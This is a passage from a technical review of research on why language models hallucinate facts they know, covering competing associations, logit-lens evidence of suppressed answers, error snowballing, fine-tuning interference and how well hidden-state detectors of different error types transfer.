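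In the original version of the account, Hu and colleagues assumed that the prompt does not favor either candidate, so frequency in training determines the answer. Their results on ScientistQA, the benchmark of choices between two similar scientists, show that this frequency cannot simply be general fame. They scored fame by the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose wrongly on 8.2% of the questions where the wrong candidate was more famous, and on 13.5% of the others. All eight model settings showed the same pattern, perhaps because models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues conclude that links between a person and a particular award, institution or field lead models to the wrong candidate.

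### Removing keywords from the question

Tong and colleagues tested the account on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ScientistQA questions for which the model had shown that it knew the deciding facts. Their analysis covers 454 wrong answers and 612 right ones. They picked out keywords, such as an award or a university, and neutralised them one at a time. To do this, they replaced the keyword's *embeddings*, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input, with the average of all the model's embeddings. Before and after each change, they measured the margin

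m = log-likelihood of the wrong name − log-likelihood of the right name,

with each log-likelihood averaged over the tokens of the name.

Neutralising a keyword shifted the margin by an average of 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for right ones. A shift of 0.453 changes the ratio of the two names' per-token probabilities by a factor of about 1.6. Neutralising unrelated words of the same length shifted the margin by an average of only 0.037 and 0.000 respectively. Since nothing else in the prompt changed, this is causal evidence that single keywords affect the choice. But Tong and colleagues report these averages without their sign, so the figures do not show which answer the keywords favoured. Positive and negative shifts also cancel in the averages, so some of the unrelated words may have had sizeable effects too.

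The researchers next tested whether each keyword is more strongly linked to one of the two scientists. The model wrote 20 short texts about each scientist for every keyword. For questions the model had answered wrongly, the keyword appeared in 41% of the texts about the scientist whose profile supplied it and in 8% of the texts about the other. For questions it had answered correctly, the figures were 39% and 7%. This evidence is correlational, and it is weaker than it looks because the researchers took the keywords from details that distinguish the two profiles. A model that simply knows who won which award would show the same difference between the scientists.

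Both tests found strong associations behind right answers as well as wrong ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that errors depend on the balance between associations. They counted two keywords as competing if they shifted the margin in opposite directions, each by more than 0.1. In another correlational result, 19.3% of keyword pairs competed in questions the model got wrong, compared with 13.7% in questions it got right (95% interval for the difference: 2.3 to 8.7 percentage points).

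To test the balance causally, they took 91 wrong answers with a competing pair of keywords and sampled ten new answers to each question under several conditions:

| Keyword neutralised | Right answers | Right answers when unrelated words were neutralised instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | |
| The one favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| The one favouring the right answer | 15.4% | 32.5% |
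| Both | 25.9% | 27.7% |

This is the best evidence that associations compete while the model is answering. The effects would probably be smaller for errors in general, because the researchers chose questions with strong opposing keywords. The model also gave the right answer in over a third of samples without any intervention, so many of these errors were already unstable. The experiment does not show where a keyword's influence comes from.

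### Varying how often an association occurs in training

To test whether the pull comes from frequency, Tong and colleagues continued training three small models on sentences about 50 pairs of fictional people. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. One institution appeared in 2 of these sentences and another in 2 to 28, depending on the condition. The institution that was common for one member of a pair was rare for the other.

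The models then had to choose between the two people from short biographies. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it gave no logical reason to prefer either person. The researchers compared the margin when this institution was more common for the wrong person with the margin when it was more common for the right person. A positive difference means unequal exposure pulled the model towards the wrong person.

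| Model | Difference at equal exposure | Difference at most unequal exposure | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope is the fitted rise from equal to most unequal exposure. It was positive in all nine runs, three for each model, but ten times as large for Ministral as for Llama. This is causal evidence that how often an association appears in training affects later choices, but only for continued training of a model's last four layers. The slope measures a shift in preference, not the number of new errors.

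This result supports the second factor in the odds formula, the link between the question's wording and a key, at least as well as the first, how common a key is. Tong and colleagues present it as a test of the first factor, but each person had 40 sentences in every condition, and only the mix of institutions changed. For real people, the role of frequency is still an inference, because neither Tong and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues could count associations in the models' original training text.

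The account may also explain only a small share of errors on ordinary questions. Tong and colleagues classed 57% of the errors on ScientistQA questions with known facts as distraction by a competing association, but only 11% of all errors on TriviaQA, although the labeling rules differed between the datasets.

### How the right answer rises and falls across layers

If a wrong answer displaces a right one, the right one might be detectable at an earlier layer. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Llama-2-7B-chat, a 32-layer model. For each fact, they paired a prompt that the model completed correctly with one that it did not. After "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model gave the right answer, mathematics. When asked for Barrow's professional field in a prompt ending with "It is", the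 model replied that this was unclear from the information provided.

Jiang and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer to show which token the model would produce if processing stopped there. For each type of fact, they found the layer at which the right answer's first token most often ranked first. On average, it ranked first there in 78% of cases when recall succeeded, but in only 31% when recall failed. They conclude that in most failures the model never extracts the right answer.

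In other cases, the right answer's score rose in the middle layers, much as it does in successful recall, and then fell. Near the end of the model, the *MLP* modules, which process each token's hidden state separately, lowered that score and raised the wrong output's score.

These readings are correlational. A low rank under the logit lens also does not prove that the information is missing, because a layer may hold it in a form that the output step cannot decode. The averages include some replies that are not hallucinations. When the researchers sorted about 200 errors by hand, only about half named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies like the one about Barrow.

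*In-Context Fixation* (2026) provides causal evidence for late suppression, but in a classification task. It gave Llama-3.2-1B worked examples whose labels led the model to a wrong answer. The logit lens still showed the right answer in nearly all cases at layers 9 to 11 of 16, but in none by layer 14, compared with 49% in a control condition. Copying the control run's activity into the five most influential layers closed 89% of the gap between the two conditions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) also found that cases where a model obeyed a negative instruction and cases where it did not diverged only in the last few of 28 layers. A clue like "not associated with the All-Stars" might fail at the same stage, though nobody has traced that example through the layers.

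The latent-key account loosely fits the more common pattern in Jiang and colleagues' data. If the wrong association dominates early, nothing triggers retrieval of the right answer. The fit is loose because the account is about probabilities and makes no prediction about layers.

### Errors that lead to further errors

A model's earlier output is part of the context for what it generates next, so one wrong answer can lead to another. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether any US senator had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania. It answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a separate session, it said Hale attended Bowdoin. On similar questions, GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning, and then justified the answer. When the researchers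 presented the false justifications separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

All of these justifications were false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on the check. The separate session removed the earlier error but also changed the question, so the comparison cannot isolate the error's effect.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect of earlier errors by writing errors into the conversation history. The models had to keep a running sum of numbers from a list in the prompt. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the histories were equally long. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that used thinking were unaffected. This is causal evidence, but only about simple arithmetic for which the prompt supplied everything the models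 needed to know.

Some newer work comes closer to factual questions. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in a text and tested whether models repeated them. Among models with the usual attention-based design, the number of facts a model knew hardly predicted whether it repeated the false ones. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong choices that seven open models made on a multiple-choice test repeated mistakes already in the conversation. Seeing an answer there also made the models more confident, even when that answer was wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Some, especially GPT-OSS-20B, did much worse than without the draft, even when they had correctly judged it to be wrong.

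*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) treats snowballing as another case of competing associations. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the link to the wrong output, much as mentioning *The Lion King* strengthens the link to Elton John.

For long factual answers, the evidence is mostly correlational. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Part of this increase is a ceiling effect. The smallest model erred about 74% of the time even after a supported claim, so its ratio could not exceed 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, and they also rise, from about 1.4 to 2.4.

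The pattern also held when Chakrabarti kept only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. This excludes topics on which a model gets everything right or everything wrong, which could explain the similar "momentum" that ul Islam and colleagues reported. But difficult facts may still cluster within an answer.

Chakrabarti also intervened between an unsupported claim and the next one, lowering the probability of tokens on which the model and a stronger model disagreed more than usual. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, so what happens between two claims affects the second. But the first error stayed in place, so the experiment does not show that it caused the second. Some of the stronger model's knowledge may also have entered through its probabilities.

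### Facts disturbed by fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, and that their tendency to hallucinate rises linearly with the number of new facts they learn.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained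 only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%. The loss therefore came from learning new facts rather than from practice with the question format.

To find out how new facts do this damage, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, whereas learning places with random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 invented places, they also varied the resemblance to real cities in four steps. They measured resemblance before fine-tuning by the cosine similarity between the hidden states for invented places and real cities, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

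| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is causal evidence that the kind of name matters. It counts against the explanations that the model runs out of capacity or merely learns to answer regardless of what it knows, because in either case both kinds of name would cause similar damage.

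Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. Training on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by about

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨v_j, v_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, the u's are answer vectors (ū is their average under the model's current prediction), the v's are subject vectors, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. If "Greece" overtakes "Italy", the model gets Milan wrong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

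The explanation works less well when the number of new facts varies. It implies that total interference grows with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one. Using the similarities in the table as the overlaps gives about 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000 for a million identifiers and 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should have done more damage, but they did less. Either the measured similarities greatly overstate the overlap that matters, or the formula leaves something out. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as qualitative.

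It is also unclear whether fine-tuning erases the old facts or only makes them harder to recall, and Kaplan and colleagues consider both possible. In the medical fine-tuning experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply on open-ended general-knowledge questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, so at least some of the facts must have survived.

The 20-prompt test in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment shows only what the model knew before fine-tuning. A later wrong answer is an HK+ error only if the fine-tuned model can still pass a test of the same fact.

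## What hidden states reveal about the two kinds

If a model produces HK+ and HK- errors through different processes, its hidden states may differ too. In the 2024 paper that introduced the labels, Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort a model's answers into right answers to known questions, HK+ errors and HK- errors.

### A three-way classifier

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which can separate classes only with a flat boundary. Its input was the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer, and the researchers compared results across layers. For each experiment, they randomly sampled 1,000 examples of each class, trained on 70% of them, and tested on the rest. They repeated this with three random seeds.

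On TriviaQA, accuracy reached 60% to 70% under the Snowballing prompts and about 50% under the Truthful, Persona and Alice-Bob prompts. Guessing would give 33%. Results on Natural Questions were similar.

A classifier that recognised one class perfectly and guessed between the other two would score 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 67%, so even the best result does not show that hidden states separate all three classes. The baseline may also be slightly higher than 33% under the milder prompts, because no model made 1,000 HK+ errors under them and Simhi and colleagues used all the HK+ errors they had. If they kept 1,000 examples of each of the other classes, a classifier that always chose one of those classes would score up to 38%. Classifiers trained only on HK+ and HK- errors did best under Snowballing, with nearly 80% accuracy, and stayed above chance under the other prompts.

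The HK- label comes from an ordinary prompt and the HK+ label from a changed one, so Simhi and colleagues gave all the examples similar prompts to keep the classifier from sorting the errors by their openings. Wording may still help the classifier a little, since the openings vary within each setting and those that cause more errors will be more common among the HK+ examples. Accuracy may be higher under Snowballing because, after three false answers, the hidden state carries information about whether the model is continuing the pattern. That information would not help predict errors under ordinary prompts.

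In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish HK+ errors from right answers under one kind of prompt and tested them under another. For Llama-3.1-8B, their accuracy at layer 15 was within 5% of the accuracy of probes trained and tested on the same kind of prompt, so the probes had learned more than the wording of one kind of prompt. But the experiment included no HK- errors, so it does not show that the distinction between HK+ and HK- also carries over between prompts.

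The classifier may also rely on how familiar the model is with a question's subject. HK- questions probably concern more obscure subjects on average, and Ferrando and colleagues found directions in hidden states that mark unfamiliar names. Familiarity is less useful for separating HK+ errors from right answers, because the model passed the same knowledge test for both.

### Associated and unassociated errors

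*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by how strongly they depend on what the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model asked for Barack Obama's birthplace may answer "Chicago" because the city often appears with his name in its training text. The paper calls this an *associated hallucination*. An *unassociated hallucination* would be answering "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned little and who has no particular link to the city.

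The experiment used 12,293 prompts about people, built from the open database Wikidata. The prompts covered four relations (father, mother, spouse and date of birth), each with one template, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed the prompts using greedy decoding.

To measure how much each answer depended on the subject, the researchers intervened in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. They blocked attention to the subject's name and compared the model's output probabilities before and after. If P is the original distribution, Q the distribution after blocking, and M the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

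JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y)/M(y)],

where the sums run over all possible next tokens y. It is 0 when blocking changes nothing and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If blocking changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If it changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.003.

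Cheang and colleagues labelled a wrong answer "associated" if its divergence exceeded the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. The share for Mistral was 14%.

This threshold is high. Many right answers must fall below the average for right answers, so some errors in the unassociated group depend on the subject as much as many right answers do. With a lower threshold, more errors would count as associated.

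### Comparing the hidden states

In most of Cheang and colleagues' measurements, associated errors resembled correct answers, while unassociated errors did not. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Measurement | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the subject's hidden-state vectors, relative to right answers | 1 | About 1 | Down to about 0.95 in layers 10–15 |
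| Cosine similarity of last-token states within the group, layer 25 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |
| Silhouette score against right answers | | 0.002 | 0.397 |
| Share of answers about the least-viewed people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most-viewed people | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The measurements follow the steps by which a model normally recalls a fact. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states of its name. Middle layers pass that information to the last token of the prompt, and later layers turn it into an answer. For unassociated errors, the subject's vectors were slightly shorter, and less information reached the last token. This left the last-token states closer to one another, probably because the template's wording largely determined them. For right answers and associated errors, the information about each person pushed these states apart.

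The *silhouette score* measures how well two groups separate, by comparing each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. By this measure, unassociated errors form a fairly distinct group, while associated errors overlap with correct answers.

*Entropy* showed the same pattern. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and it was low for right answers and associated errors but higher for unassociated errors. So a model can be as certain of an associated error as it is of a right answer.

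Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people appear in the training text. Associated errors made up 29% of errors about the most-viewed people and about 1% of errors about the least-viewed. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, the share of associated errors in ordinary use is likely higher than the overall 16%.

Some of the resemblance between right answers and associated errors follows from the labelling. Cheang and colleagues labelled errors as associated when they depended on attention to the subject, so they acknowledge that a strong flow of information from the subject was expected. They also corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token at each layer, which changed the output strongly for right answers and associated errors, but less for unassociated errors. This result is better evidence of a shared process because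 it comes from a different intervention than the one that produced the labels.

The clustering is harder to interpret because there were only four templates. If one relation accounted for most of the unassociated errors, its wording alone would make their last-token states alike. Comparing the groups within each relation would rule this out. The silhouette score uses overall distance, so it could miss a small but consistent difference along one direction.

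### Why these labels are not HK+ and HK-

It is tempting to equate associated errors with HK+ and unassociated ones with HK-. But Cheang and colleagues tested whether the wrong answer depended on the subject, and did not test whether the model knew the right one. All four combinations are possible, as these hypothetical cases illustrate:

| | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| **HK+** | The model passes the test on Obama's birthplace, but answers "Chicago" after a changed opening because of the city's link to him. | The model passes the test on a person's date of birth, but after a changed opening gives a common date that hardly depends on the name. |
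| **HK-** | The model never learned the name of a famous man's mother, and gives his wife's name instead. | The model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, and answers "Portland". |

The example of the mother's name separates the two classifications most clearly. The model has learned a great deal about the man, and its answer depends on that knowledge, but it hasn't learned his mother's name. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers may be the same kind of error.

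The 16% is therefore not an estimate of the share of HK+ errors. Identifying those errors among the wrong answers would require a separate test with other prompts, which Cheang and colleagues did not run.

The two classifications probably still overlap. Models know more about popular people, so HK+ errors should be more common in the associated group than in the unassociated one. But a model can also make an unassociated error about a fact it has stored. If it fails to recall anything about the subject, as may happen with the rare facts in WikiProfile, it may make a generic guess.

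### An earlier split by stage of recall

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for the right answer inside the model and distinguished two ways recall can fail. In an *enrichment* error, the early layers retrieve too little about the subject. In an *extraction* error, the early layers retrieve the right answer along with other attributes, but later attention modules fail to select that answer.

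The researchers used about 80,000 unfinished factual sentences, such as "The capital city of France is". They used the logit lens to read the output of the MLP modules at the last token of the subject. They classed an error as extraction if the right answer's token ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, and as enrichment otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
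|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (chat) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The test for extraction errors is much too lenient to establish knowledge, although these errors sound like HK+ errors. For Llama-2, the top 1% contains 320 tokens, and the answer can rank among them at any of 32 layers. If the rankings were random and independent across layers, the answer would reach the top 1% in at least one layer with probability 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28. Real layers are not independent, which lowers this figure, but the name of a common country or city may rank highly for many subjects. Jiang and colleagues used the far stricter criterion of first place and found the right answer in less than a third of a similar model's failures.

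Yu and colleagues also tested their account causally. They added random noise to the subject's input vectors until the model ranked the right answer above the wrong one, then exchanged individual hidden states between the original and altered runs. Early MLP modules had the largest effect on enrichment errors, while later attention modules had the largest effect on extraction errors. This is good evidence that the two groups differ in where recall fails, regardless of what the model knows about the answer.

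In other ways, extraction errors resemble Cheang and colleagues' associated errors. Yu and colleagues estimated the association between a subject and an answer from the overlap of their input vectors. For extraction errors, this estimate averaged 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one, compared with 0.81 and 0.47 for enrichment errors. Random noise also restored the preference for the right answer in 55% of attempts for extraction errors, against 14% for enrichment errors.

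The two studies seem to disagree about certainty. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but in their table the entropy is lower for these errors (4.54, against 4.76 for extraction errors), which means more certainty. The difference is small, and the figures are averages over three models, so they are weak evidence either way. Cheang and colleagues' result fits the text of the earlier paper better than its table.

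The shares also differ greatly. Yu and colleagues classed 78% of Llama-2's errors as extraction errors, while Cheang and colleagues classed 16% of LLaMA-3's as associated. The two studies used different models, questions and thresholds, and they measured different things. An error can count as an extraction error because the right answer appears in an early layer, and also as unassociated because the final answer changes little without the subject.

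### Truth or recall

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Many researchers have instead taken the success of probes to mean that the states encode whether an answer is true. Recall and correctness usually coincide, because recalled answers are usually right and guesses are usually wrong, but a model can also recall a learned association that leads to a false answer.

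Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that hidden states encode whether an answer is true. They found that this signal is strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the last answer token and 0.71 at the end of the response. The best score from output probabilities was 0.75.

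These figures cannot settle the dispute, because a probe that detects only recall would also do well on a pool of mostly unassociated errors. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the best probes reached 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.69 on associated ones.

In a more telling experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose the one it rated most likely to be right. On TriviaQA, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model did not usually give the right answer. The candidates all answered the same question, so the probe could not have chosen between them by how familiar the subject was.

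Part of this gain is automatic, because where a model's usual answer is nearly always wrong, any rule that sometimes picks another answer can only help. But the probe also helped where right and wrong answers were about equally frequent, which is harder to explain this way. It may have selected the answer with the stronger link to the question as a whole, which would again be a sign of recall, or it may have used surface features of the answers. The experiment shows that hidden states can help to choose between answers, but not what information the probe uses.

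Other results from Orgad and colleagues fit the recall account. They sorted questions by the pattern of the 30 sampled answers and trained probes to identify each pattern. For questions with more than ten different answers, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67, so the hidden states evidently carry a weaker signal of repeated errors than of scattered guessing.

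Orgad and colleagues also found no universal signal of truth. When probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, they rarely did better than a score based on output probabilities, except between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models encode several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. Their claim is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests, and closer to the position of Cheang and colleagues.

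Cheang and colleagues also don't show that hidden states contain no information about truth, since an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is well above chance. But this result may come from how they chose the errors. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average right answer does, so a probe could partly separate the two groups by the strength of that dependence. Matching right answers and associated errors on their divergence would remove this clue.

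Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, take a middle position. They trained probes to predict whether answers were correct, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. They called the signal *question-anchored* if this changed the probe's prediction and *answer-anchored* if it didn't. Across 12 models and four datasets, question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects and had higher accuracy. In answer-anchored cases, the prediction also changed little when the researchers removed the whole question.

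They conclude that hidden states signal truth in two ways. The signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the knowledge, and comes from the generated answer itself when it doesn't. This answer-anchored signal can hardly depend on whether a bare name is the correct answer, because "Columbia" is neither true nor false without a question. It may reflect how much the answer looks like a typical guess. If a longer answer restates the subject, the signal could also reflect whether the sentence fits what the model has learned.

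The link with knowledge may partly be an artefact. If blocking the question makes the probe classify most answers as wrong, its prediction will change for answers it first classified as correct and stay the same for the rest. The question-anchored group would then consist mostly of answers first classified as correct, and so be more accurate, even if there were only one kind of signal. Luo and colleagues could also predict the type of signal from the unaltered hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 for three models, but this would be expected if the types largely follow the probe's initial prediction. Comparing the two types among answers with the same initial prediction would test this explanation.

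A hidden state may also contain the right answer without indicating that the model's own answer is wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the first token of the right answer in the middle layers of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They called that token readable if it scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. In a substantial share of failures, the right answer's first token was readable, but the model selected a different one.

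They read the hidden states with three methods: the logit lens, a version of it that corrects for differences between layers, and a trained probe. Because the result depends on the method, they treat readability as a fact about what a particular method can decode, not about what the model knows or believes. Their finding supports the view that hidden states contain more information than the output reveals, but it does not show whether that information includes any judgement of truth.

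A sharper test of the dispute would compare right and wrong answers to the same question that depend equally on the subject and are equally probable. If a probe could still distinguish them on new subjects, and the wording of the answers did not explain its success, recall alone could not fully explain the result.

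## Whether a detector for one kind catches the other

If hidden states mainly reflect recall, a detector trained to recognise guesses should miss errors in which the model recalls a misleading association. Training a detector on one kind of error and testing it on the other would check this directly. Most studies of *transfer*, meaning how well a detector works on data unlike its training data, instead change the prompt, the dataset or the model. A detector can work on a new prompt and still fail on a new kind of error, so results for one change are weak evidence about the others.

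### From one kind of error to the other

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for associated errors, which depend strongly on attention to the subject, and for unassociated errors. For each kind, they used 1,000 errors and 1,000 right answers for training and 200 of each for testing. They also tried a training-free method that samples five answers to each question and measures how well those answers agree. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

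| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal did much worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones, and popularity and probability did no better than guessing on associated errors. At a cut-off of 0.5, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers.

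These tests all use the same kind of error for training and evaluation. The probe that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors was also trained on them, so its score does not show how well it would detect associated errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mix of both kinds, AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. They attribute the drop to the associated errors diluting the signal. But the training set still had 1,000 errors in total, so it contained fewer unassociated errors than before, which could explain part of the drop.

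They came closest to testing across kinds with a fine-tuning experiment. They trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its right answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

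This suggests that a detector for unassociated errors would miss most associated ones. The evidence is indirect, because fine-tuning, unlike a probe, changes the model. It is also weak evidence about HK+ and HK- errors, because Cheang and colleagues did not check whether the model knew the right answers. Neither they, nor Simhi and colleagues, nor Tong and colleagues trained a detector on only one of these kinds and tested it on the other, so their results don't settle whether a detector for one kind catches the other.

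### From one prompt to another

Simhi and colleagues found in *HACK* that a detector of HK+ errors loses relatively little performance when the prompt changes. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues had already trained probes under the Snowballing prompts and tested them under milder ones. Under Alice-Bob, these probes were on average about 5% less accurate at layer 15 than probes trained under that prompt, and they also stayed above chance under the Persona and Truthful prompts.

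The probes must have learned more than how to recognise the continuation of a false pattern, because the Truthful prompts contain no such pattern. However, different prompts often cause errors on the same questions. If versions of the same question appear in both the training and test data, some of the transfer may come from the probes recognising questions.

### From invented errors to a model's own

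Simhi and colleagues tested whether a generic dataset, the same for every model, can be used to train a detector for HK+ errors. To build it, they had Mistral write a plausible wrong answer to each question. They trained one set of classifiers on these wrong answers and the right answers, and another on each model's own HK+ errors and right answers. They added false examples to the prompts in both cases and tested all the classifiers on the model's own answers. The classifiers trained on generic data were always less accurate.

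Simhi and colleagues conclude that detectors need data specific to each model, but their comparison changes two things at once. The generic errors are not sorted by knowledge, and they are not errors that the model made while trying to answer. Mistral wrote its wrong answers in the generic data on request, and that data worked no better for Mistral than for the other models. Training on each model's own errors without sorting them into HK+ and HK- would show how much the sorting contributes.

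Training on a model's own errors also makes it possible to predict an error before the model answers. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden state at the last token of the question and report that this works for all three of their models. Generic data cannot be used this way because it pairs each question with both a right and a wrong answer. The model computes the hidden state at the end of the question before the answer begins, so the state is the same in both cases, and a classifier would have to give identical inputs opposite labels.

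The researchers therefore trained the generic classifiers at the end of the answer and applied them at the end of the question, where their accuracy was at or below chance. The change of position explains part of this failure. Classifiers trained at the end of the model's own answers also performed poorly, reaching 60% to 70% accuracy in some layers on TriviaQA with Mistral and less on Natural Questions. All these tests used the Snowballing prompts, so the classifiers may have relied partly on signs that the model was continuing a false pattern.

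### From one dataset to another

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents or data. It covers question answering, summarization and data-to-text writing, in which a model turns structured data into prose. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text responses, 52% of its question-answering responses and 46% of its summaries.

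A detector can exploit this difference without recognising any hallucinations. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others. Its AUROC was 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, then a leading method. On each of the three tasks separately, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.40 to 0.64. A linear probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly from the model's hidden states, so any detector that uses those states has access to this cue.

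The detectors failed on new data. A linear probe that scored 0.80 on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where the other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Linear probes did hardly better when moved between tasks within RAGTruth, scoring 0.45 to 0.56.

These detectors identify departures from a supplied text, so the results do not apply directly to HK+ and HK- errors. But closed-book studies face the same risk. Llama-3.1-8B fails the knowledge test on about twice as many Natural Questions items as TriviaQA items, so a detector trained on both together could do fairly well by recognising which dataset a question came from.

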